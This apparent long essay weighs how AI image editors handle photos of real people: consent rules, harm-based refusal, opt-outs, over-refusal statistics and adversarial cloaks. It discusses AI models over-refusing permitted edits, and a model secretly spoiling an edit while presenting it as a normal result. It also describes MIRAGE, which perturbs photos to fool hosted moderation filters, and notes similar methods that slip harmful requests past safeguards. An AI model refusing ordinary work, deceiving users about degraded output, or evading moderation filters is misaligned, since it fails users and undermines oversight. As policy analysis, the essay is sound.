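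Pistilli and Trevelin argue more generally that consent works badly with generative AI. People who let a system use their face or voice can't foresee everything it might produce, and they can't easily withdraw their data from a trained model. This is a serious objection to blanket permission, but a weaker one to permission for a single edit, because the colleague could look at the finished beach picture and say yes or no. The rule therefore makes most sense when each agreement covers one picture, although that is also when it takes the most effort to follow.

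### What a wrong guess costs

Once a picture has spread, neither the office worker nor the editor's maker can recall every copy. A refusal is easier to correct, because the office worker can ask the colleague and try again. This difference can justify refusing even if most people wouldn't mind.

Let *p* be the probability that the person would object, *H* the harm of making the picture against their will, and *B* the loss from refusing a picture they would have welcomed. Refusing does less damage on average when

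pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H).

If the harm of editing a photo when the person objects is 99 times the loss from refusing when they don't, the editor should refuse whenever the chance of an objection is above 1%. If the harm is only three times the loss, the threshold rises to 25%. For sexual images, the harm is very large and the loss is close to zero, which is why almost everyone supports refusing them.

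The leaving card is much harder to decide. The likely harm is some embarrassment in front of people the colleague is about to leave anyway. The loss from refusing is also larger than it first appears, because the party has a fixed date and asking her would spoil the surprise. For pictures like this, the difficulty of recalling copies does not seem enough to justify a blanket refusal.

Defenders of the rule can reply that an image editor often can't identify which pictures are harmless. A cocktail looks harmless if nothing in the request shows that the colleague gave up drinking last year. A friendly picture can also become cruel when somebody reposts it with a new caption. Kirkpatrick would probably object to the calculation itself, because on the authority view the office's enjoyment of the card doesn't give it the right to make one.

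### Consent rules on paper

Some companies already have consent rules. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* prohibited users from editing pictures of any real person "without their explicit consent", with no exception for friendly edits. The same page offered public figures a form for opting out of pictures that users generate from text, so OpenAI required consent for edits but allowed text-generated pictures of public figures unless they objected.

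The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This is much narrower than the 2025 rule, which would forbid the leaving card until the colleague agreed. The new rule would probably allow the card as long as nobody could mistake it for a real holiday photo. For de Ruiter, avoiding deception is only one of three conditions, and not the most important. Kirkpatrick's objection doesn't depend on anyone being deceived, since the forged cheque is wrong even if the bank spots the forgery.

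Adobe (2026) does not generally require users to get consent first. Its guidelines for generative AI forbid users to violate other people's privacy or publicity rights, so whether they need consent depends mostly on the law. Few laws cover clothed, friendly pictures, so in many places the office worker could probably make the card with Adobe's tools.

A rule in the terms of use also does little unless the product applies it. OpenAI promotes ChatGPT Images 2.5 as better at changing a photo's setting while keeping its details, which is what the leaving card needs. OpenAI also warns that the added realism could make deepfakes more convincing. The model's system card describes several checks for forbidden content, but no step for asking whether the person in the photo agreed.

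OpenAI did require Sora users to attest that the person depicted had agreed, though it took their word for it. It also applied stricter limits to pictures of children, and let people who had registered their own likeness restrict embarrassing scenes or major changes to their appearance. The company could presumably require the same attestation in its image editor. It can now suspend a user who breaks its likeness rule, but the colleague can report a breach only if she finds out about the picture.

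## The case for proceeding unless the request is harmful

People who reject a consent rule think the editor should make the beach picture, because it is unlikely to hurt anyone. They don't think a real face in the photo is a reason to refuse. They want the system to consider what the requester is asking for and refuse edits that would deceive, humiliate, threaten or sexualize somebody.

This view is easier to apply than a consent requirement. An image editor can't tell from a portrait whether the person in it agreed to appear in a beach scene, but it can usually distinguish a beach scene from a fake arrest. A developer who requires consent but can't verify it must refuse everyone, including users who have permission.

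That would stop a lot of ordinary editing. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the announcement of its new image generator, suggests restoring an old family photo, trying out hairstyles, putting yourself in front of a landmark, and erasing a photobomber. In most of these cases, people are editing their own pictures. The photobomber hasn't agreed to the edit but probably wouldn't mind being removed.

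Journalists and satirists also need to edit real faces. A newspaper that blurs protesters' faces to protect them alters photos of real people without asking them. A consent rule would let the targets of satire veto it, so Obama could have blocked Jordan Peele's fake video of him.

Most edits are plausibly harmless, but developers publish little evidence either way. OpenAI's recent system cards mainly report tests on prompts written to produce forbidden pictures, and the company warns that these prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. The number of images doesn't settle the matter, because it multiplies both wrongful refusals and upset people. At 3 billion images a week, one of either for every thousand images would mean about 3 million a week.

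A defender of this view can treat an objection as evidence of harm, whereas Kirkpatrick would treat it as decisive. If the office worker types that the colleague hates having her picture taken, the edit is more likely to hurt her, and the system should take that into account. A politician's objection to a satirical picture should count for much less. A photographer's notice against AI editing is harder to weigh because it isn't evidence of what the colleague wants. The developer would have to decide whether overriding the photographer is itself a harm.

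### From blanket refusals to an opt-out

OpenAI used to refuse much more. In *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, a notice on its user forum, the company said that its early image generator DALL-E would reject uploads containing realistic faces. It would also reject attempts to depict any public figure, not only prominent politicians as before. One user asked whether this covered Napoleon, King Tut and the Mona Lisa. During the 2024 elections, ChatGPT still refused to generate images of real people, which OpenAI described as a guard against deceptive uses.

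When OpenAI launched 4o image generation in ChatGPT on 25 March 2025, it stopped trying to block every picture of an adult public figure, according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). Instead, it applied the limits it already used for edits of uploaded photos of people, including limits on violence, hateful imagery and erotic content. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI said the change could help "educational, historical, satirical and political speech".

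The system kept some blanket rules. At launch it would not edit uploaded photos of realistic-looking children, so parents could not use it on pictures of their own children. It also refused to imitate any living artist's style, even if the artist had not objected, whereas politicians had to opt out to avoid being depicted.

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, argued in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that AI lab employees shouldn't decide what other people may create, partly because users kept finding good uses that nobody at the company had imagined. She also thought that staff weighed risks and benefits unfairly when they asked whether something as minor as a better meme was worth the worst case. In her view, this undervalued small moments of humour and connection. The downside of refusing is also easy to overlook, because nobody sees the pictures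 that people never got to make.

Jang's most persuasive examples are "make this person's eyes look more Asian" and "make this person heavier". She said the model's earlier refusals of such requests unintentionally implied that these features were offensive. The model could also have refused people who wanted to edit their own photos. But an office bully could use the second instruction on a colleague's portrait. Jang's approach works only if the system has enough context to distinguish between these uses.

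The technology site BGR complained that OpenAI had released the tool without first telling people where to opt out. It also argued that people who could draw political cartoons had never needed ChatGPT, and that viewers would recognize a cartoon as satire. The first argument is weak, since most people can't draw a recognizable politician. The second is stronger, because a lot of satire works well without looking like a photograph. UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, observed that Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could.

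For satire, an opt-out also brings back some of the problem with a consent rule, because a politician who dislikes being mocked can opt out and lose nothing by it. A developer more committed to free expression could limit the opt-out to pictures that might be mistaken for real ones.

The list did little for private people. OpenAI's July 2025 guidance offered the form only to public figures, although Jang said the list was for "anyone who can be depicted by our models", which could mean everyone once users can upload photos. One reader of Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" people, a group that would have included the colleague.

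### What OpenAI's rules allow now

OpenAI's current usage policies come close to the harm-based view and treat deception as the main harm. They require consent only for uses of a person's likeness that could confuse people about what is authentic. They do not mention an opt-out for public figures.

The rules are stricter about elections. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if the advocacy is only implied. It also forbids deceptive synthetic media. A single, obviously satirical picture of a senator would probably be allowed, but a batch of them tailored to different groups of voters would not.

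OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a compromise for requests for images that depict election interference or might discourage voting. The system makes a cartoon-like illustration instead of a realistic picture, so viewers are less likely to mistake the scene for evidence, and there is still room for social commentary. This could work for many pictures of public figures. It would help the colleague less if she objected to the cocktail rather than the realism, because a cartoon would still show her with it.

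OpenAI chose an opt-in rule for video. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) said at launch that the system would block videos of real people unless they had consented through a feature called "cameo", later renamed "characters". The block evidently failed in some cases, because users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. In October 2025, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and several talent organisations about protecting voices and likenesses, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). One harm-based reason to treat video more strictly is that a realistic fake that moves and speaks can deceive people in more ways than a still picture can.

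### How often the filters refuse harmless requests

The best figures on wrongful refusals come from OpenAI's addendum of March 2025. The company tested its system first with only the filters on prompts and finished pictures, then with the chat model also able to refuse. It gave each version a safety score for how well it avoided producing forbidden pictures, and a second score for how well it avoided refusing allowed requests. A perfect score on either is 1.

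| Test | Safety, filters only | Safety, with chat refusals | Avoiding over-refusal, filters only | Avoiding over-refusal, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from outside testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated tests | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world text prompts | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

In the automated tests, letting the chat model refuse cut the rate of unsafe results from 3.1% to 2.5%, but raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 10.1% to 17.0%. With the outside testers' prompts, wrongful refusals more than doubled. This is good evidence for Jang's complaint that an extra layer of caution can have bigger downsides than it appears to.

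On real-world prompts, wrongful refusals rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%, so ordinary users probably had far fewer of them than the stress tests suggest. But this test used only text prompts, so it is weak evidence of how often people who upload a photo are wrongly refused.

The scores also measure how well the system follows OpenAI's rules, rather than how well it respects the wishes of the person in the photo. Refusing to make the leaving card counts as an error if the rules allow the card, even if the colleague would have hated it. Refusing an edit that the rules forbid counts as a success, even if she had agreed to it.

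OpenAI's age check gives a better idea of what happened to people editing their own photos. It sorted uploads by whether they showed a realistic adult, a realistic child or no realistic person. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it correctly identified 97% of the children but only 77.6% of the 919 adults. It recognized 99% of the realistic people as people, so it must have classed roughly a fifth of the adults as children. Because the system would not edit photos of children, those adults could not have edited pictures of themselves.

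OpenAI had tuned the check to treat borderline cases as children, and few people would want it to err the other way, given the harm at stake. The rate for ordinary users could also have been much lower if the test set contained many young-looking adults. Still, a rule that seems to affect only children can also block many adults.

Later results for Sora 2 suggest that filters can become safer without refusing more. Its output filter's score for avoiding wrongful blocks ranged from 94.6% for self-harm to 99.1% for extremism and hate. For sexual content involving a real person's likeness, the filter scored 98.4% on safety and 97.6% on avoiding wrongful blocks, both higher than for sexual content without a likeness. But these figures exclude refusals made before the video was generated, and in the 2025 image tests the chat model's refusals caused most of the additional wrongful refusals.

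OpenAI's 2026 system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not give a score for over-refusal. Version 2.5 showed a forbidden picture for 1.09% of the difficult prompts, down from 1.64%, but outsiders can't tell whether this made it refuse more harmless requests.

The OpenAI card for version 2.0 shows that a system can become safer without simply refusing more. In its ordinary mode, 22.0% of the pictures generated from difficult prompts broke the rules before filtering. In "thinking" mode, which tries to turn a forbidden request into a safe one, only 6.7% did, so the filters had much less to catch. With the filters included, the two modes were almost equally safe, at 99.1% and 99.2%.

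### Meta's three days with Muse Image

Meta tried a much looser rule when it launched Muse Image on 7 July 2026. This was the first image generator from Meta Superintelligence Labs, and it was built into the Meta AI assistant. Users could type "@" and the name of a public Instagram account, and the model would use that account's pictures as a reference. Ticong (2026), in *Meta’s Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent*, explains that a prompt could also combine references, for example to put a person from one account in a particular outfit or place. The office worker would have needed only the colleague's Instagram name, not the conference portrait.

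Meta switched the feature on for all accounts except private ones and those of users under 18. Bradbury (2026) reports in *Turn off this Meta setting before someone generates AI images of you* that users who wanted to opt out had to open the "Sharing and reuse" menu in their Instagram settings and turn off two switches, one for posts and one for reels (short videos). Meta was still rolling out the feature, so some users might not have been able to find the setting yet. Pictures that other people had already made stayed in circulation.

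Meta also did not notify account holders. The privacy company Proton noted that reporters had made images of people they had never followed or interacted with. The legal site FindLaw says Instagram may notify people when another account directly reuses their posts, so Meta could have done the same for AI pictures but chose not to.

Critics objected most strongly to the default. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported in the Reuters article *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that the actor Hannah Einbinder had urged her followers to turn the feature off. SAG-AFTRA said anything other than "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" was unacceptable. Common Dreams reported that J.B. Branch of Public Citizen accused Meta of burying the opt-out in account settings. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said people who posted photos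 years ago could not have expected an AI image generator to use them.

A public account is also weak evidence that its owner agrees to much. A speaker in a discussion published by Lawfare noted that some people have had to make their social media public for immigration or border checks. Others need a public profile to find customers.

Meta defended the feature by telling Axios that it had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. A spokesperson told The Guardian that users could report content that broke the rules, and that adults could opt out with "easy-to-use controls".

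On Friday 10 July, Meta withdrew the feature and added a note to its launch announcement saying the feature had "missed the mark, so it's no longer available". The Decoder reported the withdrawal in *Meta kills Muse Image feature that let anyone generate AI photos* and thought the feature would probably not have survived European data protection rules anyway. SAG-AFTRA welcomed the decision.

Meta kept the rest of Muse Image, including the ability to edit and combine uploaded photos. The Heritage Foundation's *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed* argues that tagging only made it easier to create AI pictures of real people and was not a new technological function. Someone could presumably still save a photo from a public account, upload it and try the same edit.

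After the episode, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted guardrails, including for data privacy, while the Cato Institute's *Meta’s AI Image Tool Pullback Shows the Market* argued that the market, rather than the government, should police such tools. The public reaction worked quickly in this case, but it involved a famous company, a named feature and angry actors. A single edit of an office worker's portrait would be unlikely to provoke a similar reaction.

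The failure of Muse Image does not refute the harm-based view as a whole. Most editing tools work on a photo the requester already has, whereas Meta fetched pictures of other people from its own social network. A supporter of the harm-based view could consistently require an opt-in before a company supplies somebody's photos, and still let people edit the photos they upload.

### When the depicted person never finds out

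An opt-out can protect someone who never learns of a particular edit. If the colleague had turned off both Instagram switches on 7 July, nobody could have used her account in a prompt the next day, whether or not she heard that they had tried. But she would first have had to hear about the feature. Suppose that 30% of the people who would object had heard in time, and that half of those had found the switches and used them. The opt-out would have protected only 15% of them. (These numbers are invented, but the real ones would have to be very high for the opt-out to protect most people.)

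The switches were also controlled by the account holder, who was not always the person depicted. SAN's *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature* quotes a post in which the social media expert Sarah Whittle asked what would happen to people, including children, who appeared on someone else's public profile without agreeing to this. The colleague could have opted out and still appeared in a team photo on her employer's account. If she had no Instagram account, she would have had no switch to use. Meta did not explain how the tool handled children shown in adults' posts.

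Meta could have solved part of the problem by notifying people. It knew which account the requester had tagged, so it could have sent that account's owner a copy of the picture and a link to the opt-out. If the picture was for a leaving card, the notice could have waited until after the party. The notice would have come too late to stop the first picture, but it would have let people report it and prevent the next one.

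None of this works for a portrait saved from a conference website, because the file isn't linked to an account. To apply an opt-out, the editor would have to recognize the colleague's face and check it against a list of people who had objected. To opt out, people would have to give the company images of their faces, and the company would have to scan everyone else's uploads for matches. OpenAI forbids its customers to build facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, which suggests how sensitive such a list would be.

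A defender of the harm-based view could reply that if the colleague never finds out and nobody misuses the picture, she has lost nothing. Anyone who agrees with Kirkpatrick about the secret deepfake will reject this. Even if the reply is right, it covers only pictures that stay harmless. Someone whose picture becomes the subject of office gossip may find out only after it has spread, when opting out no longer helps.

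So private people have to rely mostly on the harm checks. These are far from perfect, even for the most obvious abuses. The Lawfare speaker said developers still had no reliable way to prevent nudification. OpenAI's Sora 2 system card acknowledges that unauthorized use of a likeness is "highly context dependent", and that some misuse can't be judged without more information.

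## The case for letting a mark in the image spoil the edit

The consent rules and harm checks described so far work only if a company applies them, so they don't stop someone who runs an open-weight editor at home. A protection mark could still work in that case because it is part of the photo. Before the conference puts the portrait online, the photographer runs it through a program that adds the mark by making changes too faint for people to notice. If the mark works, anyone who edits the portrait gets a useless picture.

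A mark that spoils the edit requires little effort from the people involved. The photographer adds it once, and doesn't have to trust the requester or guess what they will ask for. The colleague doesn't have to find an opt-out page, and the editor's maker doesn't have to scan her face or judge whether a beach scene would embarrass her. The mark also works as a simple permission system, because the photographer can keep a clean copy and give it to anyone who has permission.

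A mark can also be useful without stopping everybody. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) point out in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* that people could already forge photos in Photoshop, and that AI made this easy. They wanted to make malicious editing difficult again, and accepted that nobody could make it impossible. By that standard, a mark is worth having if it stops someone who would spend thirty seconds on a cruel picture, even if an expert could remove it.

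### How image cloaking works

Image cloaking exploits a weakness in neural networks. A change too small for people to see can make a network badly misread a picture, if someone calculates the change from the network's responses. Computer scientists call the altered picture an adversarial example, and they usually worry about attackers making them. In cloaking, the owner of a photo makes one to protect it.

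PhotoGuard, the method that Salman and colleagues developed, targets the encoder, the part of the editor that turns a photo into numbers. It searches for a small change δ that makes the encoder treat the photo x almost like a plain grey picture:

minimize ‖E(x + δ) − E(grey)‖²

Here E is the encoder, and no colour value in the photo may change by more than 16 steps on a scale of 255. The edit then depends almost entirely on the written instruction. When Salman and colleagues cloaked a photo of two men watching tennis and asked for a wedding, Stable Diffusion 1.5 still produced men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws. A second version of PhotoGuard steered the whole generation process towards a grey picture, and the suits disappeared too. This version needed so much memory that the researchers had to shorten the calculation to run it.

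Adding random noise of the same strength barely affected the edits, so the protection comes from the calculated pattern and not from making the photo slightly grainy.

*EditShield* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method for editors that follow plain instructions such as "add fireworks to the sky". It pushes the encoded photo away from the original in whatever direction works, rather than towards grey. The program blurs, rotates and crops the photo while searching for a change that works, so that the protection depends less on the exact pixels.

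Both methods corrupt the photo as it enters the editor. The VETO cloak from Grebe and colleagues instead disrupts the attention that newer editors use to draw on the photo repeatedly during the edit. When an editor draws the colleague's left eye in the beach picture, the canvas tokens there should concentrate their attention on the few portrait tokens that contain her left eye. VETO changes the portrait so that this attention spreads out and the canvas receives a mixture of eye, jacket and wall.

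Grebe and colleagues measure the spread with entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated and high when it is even. Their program tries to maximize

L = H(A<sup>c→x</sup>) + H(A<sup>x→c</sup>), where H(A) = −Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> log A<sub>ij</sub>.

A is a table of attention weights from inside the editor, and A<sub>ij</sub> is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The letter c stands for the canvas and x for the portrait. The first term covers attention from canvas tokens to portrait tokens, and the second covers the reverse.

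Suppose one canvas token gives 40% of its attention to the portrait. If all of that goes to a single patch, the token adds −0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.37, to the total. If the token divides it equally among four patches, it adds −4 × 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.92. The program therefore favors the even split. It can also raise the total by drawing more attention to the portrait, as long as that attention stays spread across the patches.

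This is a little surprising, because the obvious way to protect a portrait is to reduce the editor's attention to it, as an earlier cloak called DeContext does. When Grebe and colleagues used the same goal in their own method, the share of successful edits rose by 5 percentage points on FLUX.2 and by 19 on FIBO-Edit, another open-weight editor. They attribute this to the remaining attention, which can still fall on the most informative patches.

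The photographer doesn't know what a future requester will type, and the canvas in a real edit depends on it. VETO leaves the instruction empty and uses a noisy copy of the portrait as a substitute canvas:

c<sub>t</sub> = (1 − t)E(x + δ) + tη

Here η is random noise and t is its proportion. The substitute is a reasonable guess, since any successful edit of the portrait will share a lot with the portrait. The program then works as follows:

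1. It encodes the current version of the portrait and mixes noise into a copy to make the canvas.
2. It runs the editor on both and calculates L, averaging over ten noise levels.
3. It works backwards through the network to find which direction to move each colour value to increase L.
4. It moves each value two steps in that direction, then trims any total change that exceeds the limit.
5. It repeats this 100 times and saves the result.

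Grebe and colleagues also tried 800 rounds, which took a little over nine minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor, so the usual 100 rounds should take about a minute. That is a short wait for a portrait photographer with the right hardware, but most people who post photos don't have that hardware and would need somebody to run the program for them.

### How much VETO prevents

To test the cloak, Grebe and colleagues built a set of 300 editing tasks called VetoBench. A third are ordinary edits, a third would defame the person shown, and a third add graphic violence. Half of the tasks in each group keep the existing scene and half use a new one. The source pictures are synthetic, so the tests didn't defame any real person.

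Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash counted an edit as a success only if it followed the instruction, kept the person recognizable and looked convincing. On FLUX.2, the success rate fell from 81.00% without protection to 3.33% with VETO. Human judges also found that few of the edits worked.

This result looks better in some ways and worse in others when compared with those of the other cloaks. Grebe and colleagues adapted each cloak to both editors and chose a strength that balanced protecting the photo with limiting damage to it. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded despite the cloak, as rated by Gemini.

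| Protection | Largest colour change, FLUX.2 / FIBO-Edit | FLUX.2, same scene | FLUX.2, new scene | FIBO-Edit, same scene | FIBO-Edit, new scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 78.67 | 83.33 | 67.33 | 48.67 |
| PhotoGuard | 12 / 32 | 18.00 | 6.00 | 35.33 | 28.00 |
| EditShield | 8 / 32 | 6.00 | 5.33 | 10.67 | 24.67 |
| DeContext | 32 / 16 | 20.67 | 42.00 | 5.33 | 25.33 |
| VETO | 4 / 12 | 0.67 | 6.00 | 5.33 | 14.67 |

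On FLUX.2, EditShield and PhotoGuard protect against new-scene edits like the leaving card about as well as VETO does, but VETO changes the portrait much less, which matters to someone who sells portraits. On FIBO-Edit, VETO also protects better than the other two, although about one new-scene edit in seven still succeeds.

One cloak can protect against many instructions. Grebe and colleagues gave a single cloaked portrait nine harmful instructions, and it resisted all of them. In another example, someone tries to fake a romantic nightclub scene by combining a professor's photo with a photo of another person. Cloaking only the professor's photo ruins the resulting image.

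Protecting against many editors is harder. A cloak made for one version of FLUX.2 also worked on four related models, where at most 6% of edits succeeded. Grebe and colleagues also made one cloak for both FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit. But the photographer needs a copy of the editor, or of a closely related model, to calculate a cloak. If a very different editor comes out later, the photographer can't cloak the copies that people have already saved. Cropping or compressing the photo can also weaken the protection considerably.

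### Making a hosted editor refuse

Photographers can't download the commercial editors behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, so they can't calculate a VETO cloak for them. Cloaks made for an open editor also work poorly on them. *MIRAGE* reports that PhotoGuard spoiled at most about 13% of edits on any of the three companies' systems.

The MIRAGE method instead targets the moderation check that each of the three systems runs on input pictures. If the check flags a picture, the system refuses the edit, whatever the user typed. MIRAGE alters an innocent photo so that the check flags it as sexually explicit, while people still see an ordinary photo.

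The companies keep their filters secret, so MIRAGE practises on eight publicly available models. Most of them convert pictures into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the contents are similar. One is an open moderation model that scores how unsafe a picture is. The program takes a small set T of explicit images and captions and searches for a change δ that maximizes

Σ<sub>i</sub> φ<sub>i</sub>(x + δ, T).

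For an embedding model i, φ<sub>i</sub> is the average similarity between its embedding of the altered photo and its embeddings of the explicit examples. For the moderation model, the program raises the unsafe score instead. A change that misleads eight different models has a good chance of misleading a ninth that nobody outside the company has seen.

The practice models only accept small pictures, so the program also compares patches of the photo at full size. With colour changes of up to 8 steps, Grok refused 75% of photos cloaked this way, but only 17% when the program skipped the patches. Cloaking one large photo takes about 15 minutes.

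The main test used 148 images, with changes of up to 16 steps. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 refused to edit any of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image refused 88.5% and xAI's Grok Imagine refused 94.0%. The set included 48 photos of people, each with the instruction "Put this person inside an office", and all three systems refused every one of these.

These numbers are impressive, but the changes are four times as large as VETO's on FLUX.2. When *MIRAGE* limited them to 4 steps, GPT-Image-2 refused only half of the photos of people and Gemini about one in six. Larger changes can also leave visible flaws. The companies can alter their filters at any time without notice. Grok's refusal rate varied noticeably within June, and OpenAI has since released a newer image model.

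### Whose wish the mark expresses

Anyone with the photo and the right software can cloak it, and the mark doesn't record who did so or why. Chen and colleagues define the photo owner as someone who "creates or is depicted in the images". This makes no difference for a selfie, where the same person does both, but it doesn't distinguish the photographer from the colleague in the conference portrait.

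Suppose the photographer cloaks the portrait to protect their licensing income. The colleague wants to see herself on a beach, but when she uploads the portrait, she gets back a smeared version of her face. She would have to ask the photographer for an uncloaked copy. If instead she objects to AI edits and the photographer doesn't care, the portrait goes online without a cloak. She can cloak the pictures she posts herself, but the office worker needs only one unprotected photo of her, such as an old team picture.

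So cloaking mostly helps people who control their own photos, such as those who post a lot of selfies. It doesn't give people a general way to object to pictures of themselves.

A cloak also interferes with edits that nobody would mind, along with those the owner would hate. On a separate set of ordinary edits, such as changing the weather or the background, VETO cut FLUX.2's success rate from 70.00% to 2.33%. Supporters of the harm-based view would count nearly all of these failures as false blocks.

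The problem is more serious for news and politics. A government could cloak every official portrait and press photo it releases. AI editors would then ruin satirists' pictures of ministers, and a newspaper might be unable to use an AI editor to hide bystanders' faces. Politicians would have much the same veto as under a strict consent rule, except that nobody could grant an exception for satire. Well-known politicians appear in thousands of photos, so satirists could use another one. But sometimes only one photo of an event exists, and whoever releases it could decide what AI editors may do with it.

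A stranger could also cloak someone else's photo and repost it. If that copy spreads, other people will have trouble editing it and may never find out why. A visible notice is better here because people can see it and a developer can decide when to ignore it.

### A false alarm against the requester

MIRAGE can also affect another innocent person, the office worker. The worker uploads what looks like a normal portrait, but the service registers an attempt to edit a sexually explicit picture. *MIRAGE* measured how often the systems refused, but not what happened to the accounts that made the requests.

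A single flag would probably do little harm if a person reviewed it, since the reviewer would see a woman in a conference photo. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says that it monitors automatically for possible violations and that a person reviews a case before any referral to the police. But a company could restrict an account automatically after several flags, and someone editing an album of cloaked wedding photos could trigger dozens in an afternoon.

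The risk is much greater with pictures of children. A school portrait that software reads as sexually explicit could put a parent under suspicion of a serious crime. Parents are also among the people most likely to want protection for their photos. They could disguise the picture as violent instead, but this works less well on some systems. In one comparison, Gemini refused only 27% of photos disguised as violent.

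If MIRAGE became popular, false alarms could also make real abuse harder to find. Moderators would have to look through many harmless portraits, and a company might respond by making its filter less sensitive.

### Why developers may fight the marks

Developers have good reasons to stop MIRAGE from working, even if they sympathize with the people who use it. *MIRAGE* calls moderation an "attack surface" and discusses other research that uses a similar technique for the opposite purpose, to get harmful requests past the safeguards. A filter that ignored tiny calculated changes would be better at stopping those attacks, but it would also no longer misclassify the colleague's portrait as pornography.

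*MIRAGE* argues that the owner still has an advantage, because companies would rather refuse a harmless edit than produce an illegal picture. This is plausible for now, but each false refusal annoys a customer, so the advantage would probably shrink as more people cloaked their photos.

In 2023, Salman and colleagues proposed that developers provide the cloaking tools themselves and train future models to fail on photos that carry the old marks. A photographer could then cloak a portrait once and still rely on the cloak after the next model came out. Governments could compel developers who didn't volunteer. Later methods such as GuardDoor and VisiLock also build protection into the model with the developer's help.

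Cooperation from developers would solve the worst technical problem, but it would also weaken the case for spoiling the edit, because a developer that can make its model recognize a mark could have the service refuse the edit and explain why.

### Spoiling the picture or saying no

The best argument for spoiling an edit silently is that it reveals less about the protection. Chen and colleagues want their changes to be invisible partly because someone who notices the protection may try to filter it out. An open refusal confirms that the photo carries a working mark, and a harasser can then keep uploading slightly altered versions until the refusals stop. OpenAI's Model Spec describes a similar problem with secret instructions, which someone can learn a lot about from many small refusals.

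This advantage seems fairly small, because a smeared face also shows the harasser that the edit failed and that they need to try again, even though they may not know whether the photo or the editor caused the failure.

Silence is worse for the office worker, who may waste half an hour rewording the prompt without learning that somebody objected. Knowing that might have been enough to make them stop. A refusal that mentioned the mark could also suggest asking the photographer for a clean copy. If most people who upload photos of others mean well, an explanation will often protect the colleague's wishes better than a ruined picture.

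A spoiled edit can also do harm that a refusal would prevent, because it still leaves a picture to pass around. A fake nude with the colleague's face and a mangled arm might count as a success for the cloak because it wouldn't look convincing, but she would still be humiliated if it went round the office. The 3.33% figure is good evidence that VETO prevents convincing fakes, but weaker evidence that it prevents hurtful ones.

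Whether spoiling an edit is dishonest depends on who does it. When a photographer's cloak makes an editing model malfunction, nobody has lied to the user. But if a developer trains a model to recognize the mark, ruin the picture on purpose and present it as a normal result, the developer is deceiving its own user.

The Model Spec doesn't directly address spoiled edits, but its general rules point towards refusing openly. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells the model to be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction and, by default, not to withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. When honesty conflicts with keeping a secret, OpenAI ranks refusing to answer above a lie of omission. It also forbids the model to act as a self-appointed enforcer of laws or morality, so the model shouldn't sabotage the leaving card on its own initiative.

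The honesty rule is only a default, so OpenAI or a company that builds on its models can override it with an explicit instruction. A photo app could perhaps instruct the model to spoil marked photos without telling the user, though OpenAI warns that misleading people this way may still break its usage policies.

Anthropic is more direct in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it should do so openly rather than pass off a watered-down result as its best work, which Anthropic regards as a form of dishonesty.

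Neither approach means that a model has to obey a mark. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions, and the photographer is none of these. The Model Spec also gives text inside an image no authority by default. A notice across the portrait could still inform the model's decision, but OpenAI would have to tell its models to honour such notices for them to do so reliably. Even then, they might not always comply. In tests OpenAI published in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the Model Spec 87% of the time overall.

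If a cloak made the image model return a smeared face, a chat assistant could look at the result, tell the office worker that the edit had failed, and mention that the photo might be protected. An open-weight editor on somebody's own computer may have no such assistant, and there is no company to refuse the edit, so a spoiled picture may be the most the photographer can hope for.

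## The case for asking for proof of permission

Refusing, proceeding and spoiling the edit all involve guessing what the colleague wants. A company that runs its own editor can instead pause the request and ask for evidence that she agreed. The office worker then gets the card only if the colleague did agree.

People who want a strict consent rule need a way for users to prove permission, because otherwise nobody could satisfy the rule and it would amount to a ban. People who would judge requests by their harm could ask for proof in doubtful cases. For example, a colleague shown in handcuffs would know whether the picture was bullying or an old joke between friends.

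The check works best at the time of each request, because the colleague may have changed her mind since she last agreed. The office worker's prompt also specifies the picture they want, so the system can compare it with the colleague's latest answer.

### Comparing a request with somebody's conditions

In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI (2026) propose a way to automate this comparison. They write mainly about artists whose work developers use to train models. Artists who agree to training can't control what people later generate, and those who refuse also rule out uses they would have welcomed. Existing opt-out schemes treat silence as consent. Hutiri and colleagues instead want the system to require explicit permission and to check for it when somebody enters a prompt.

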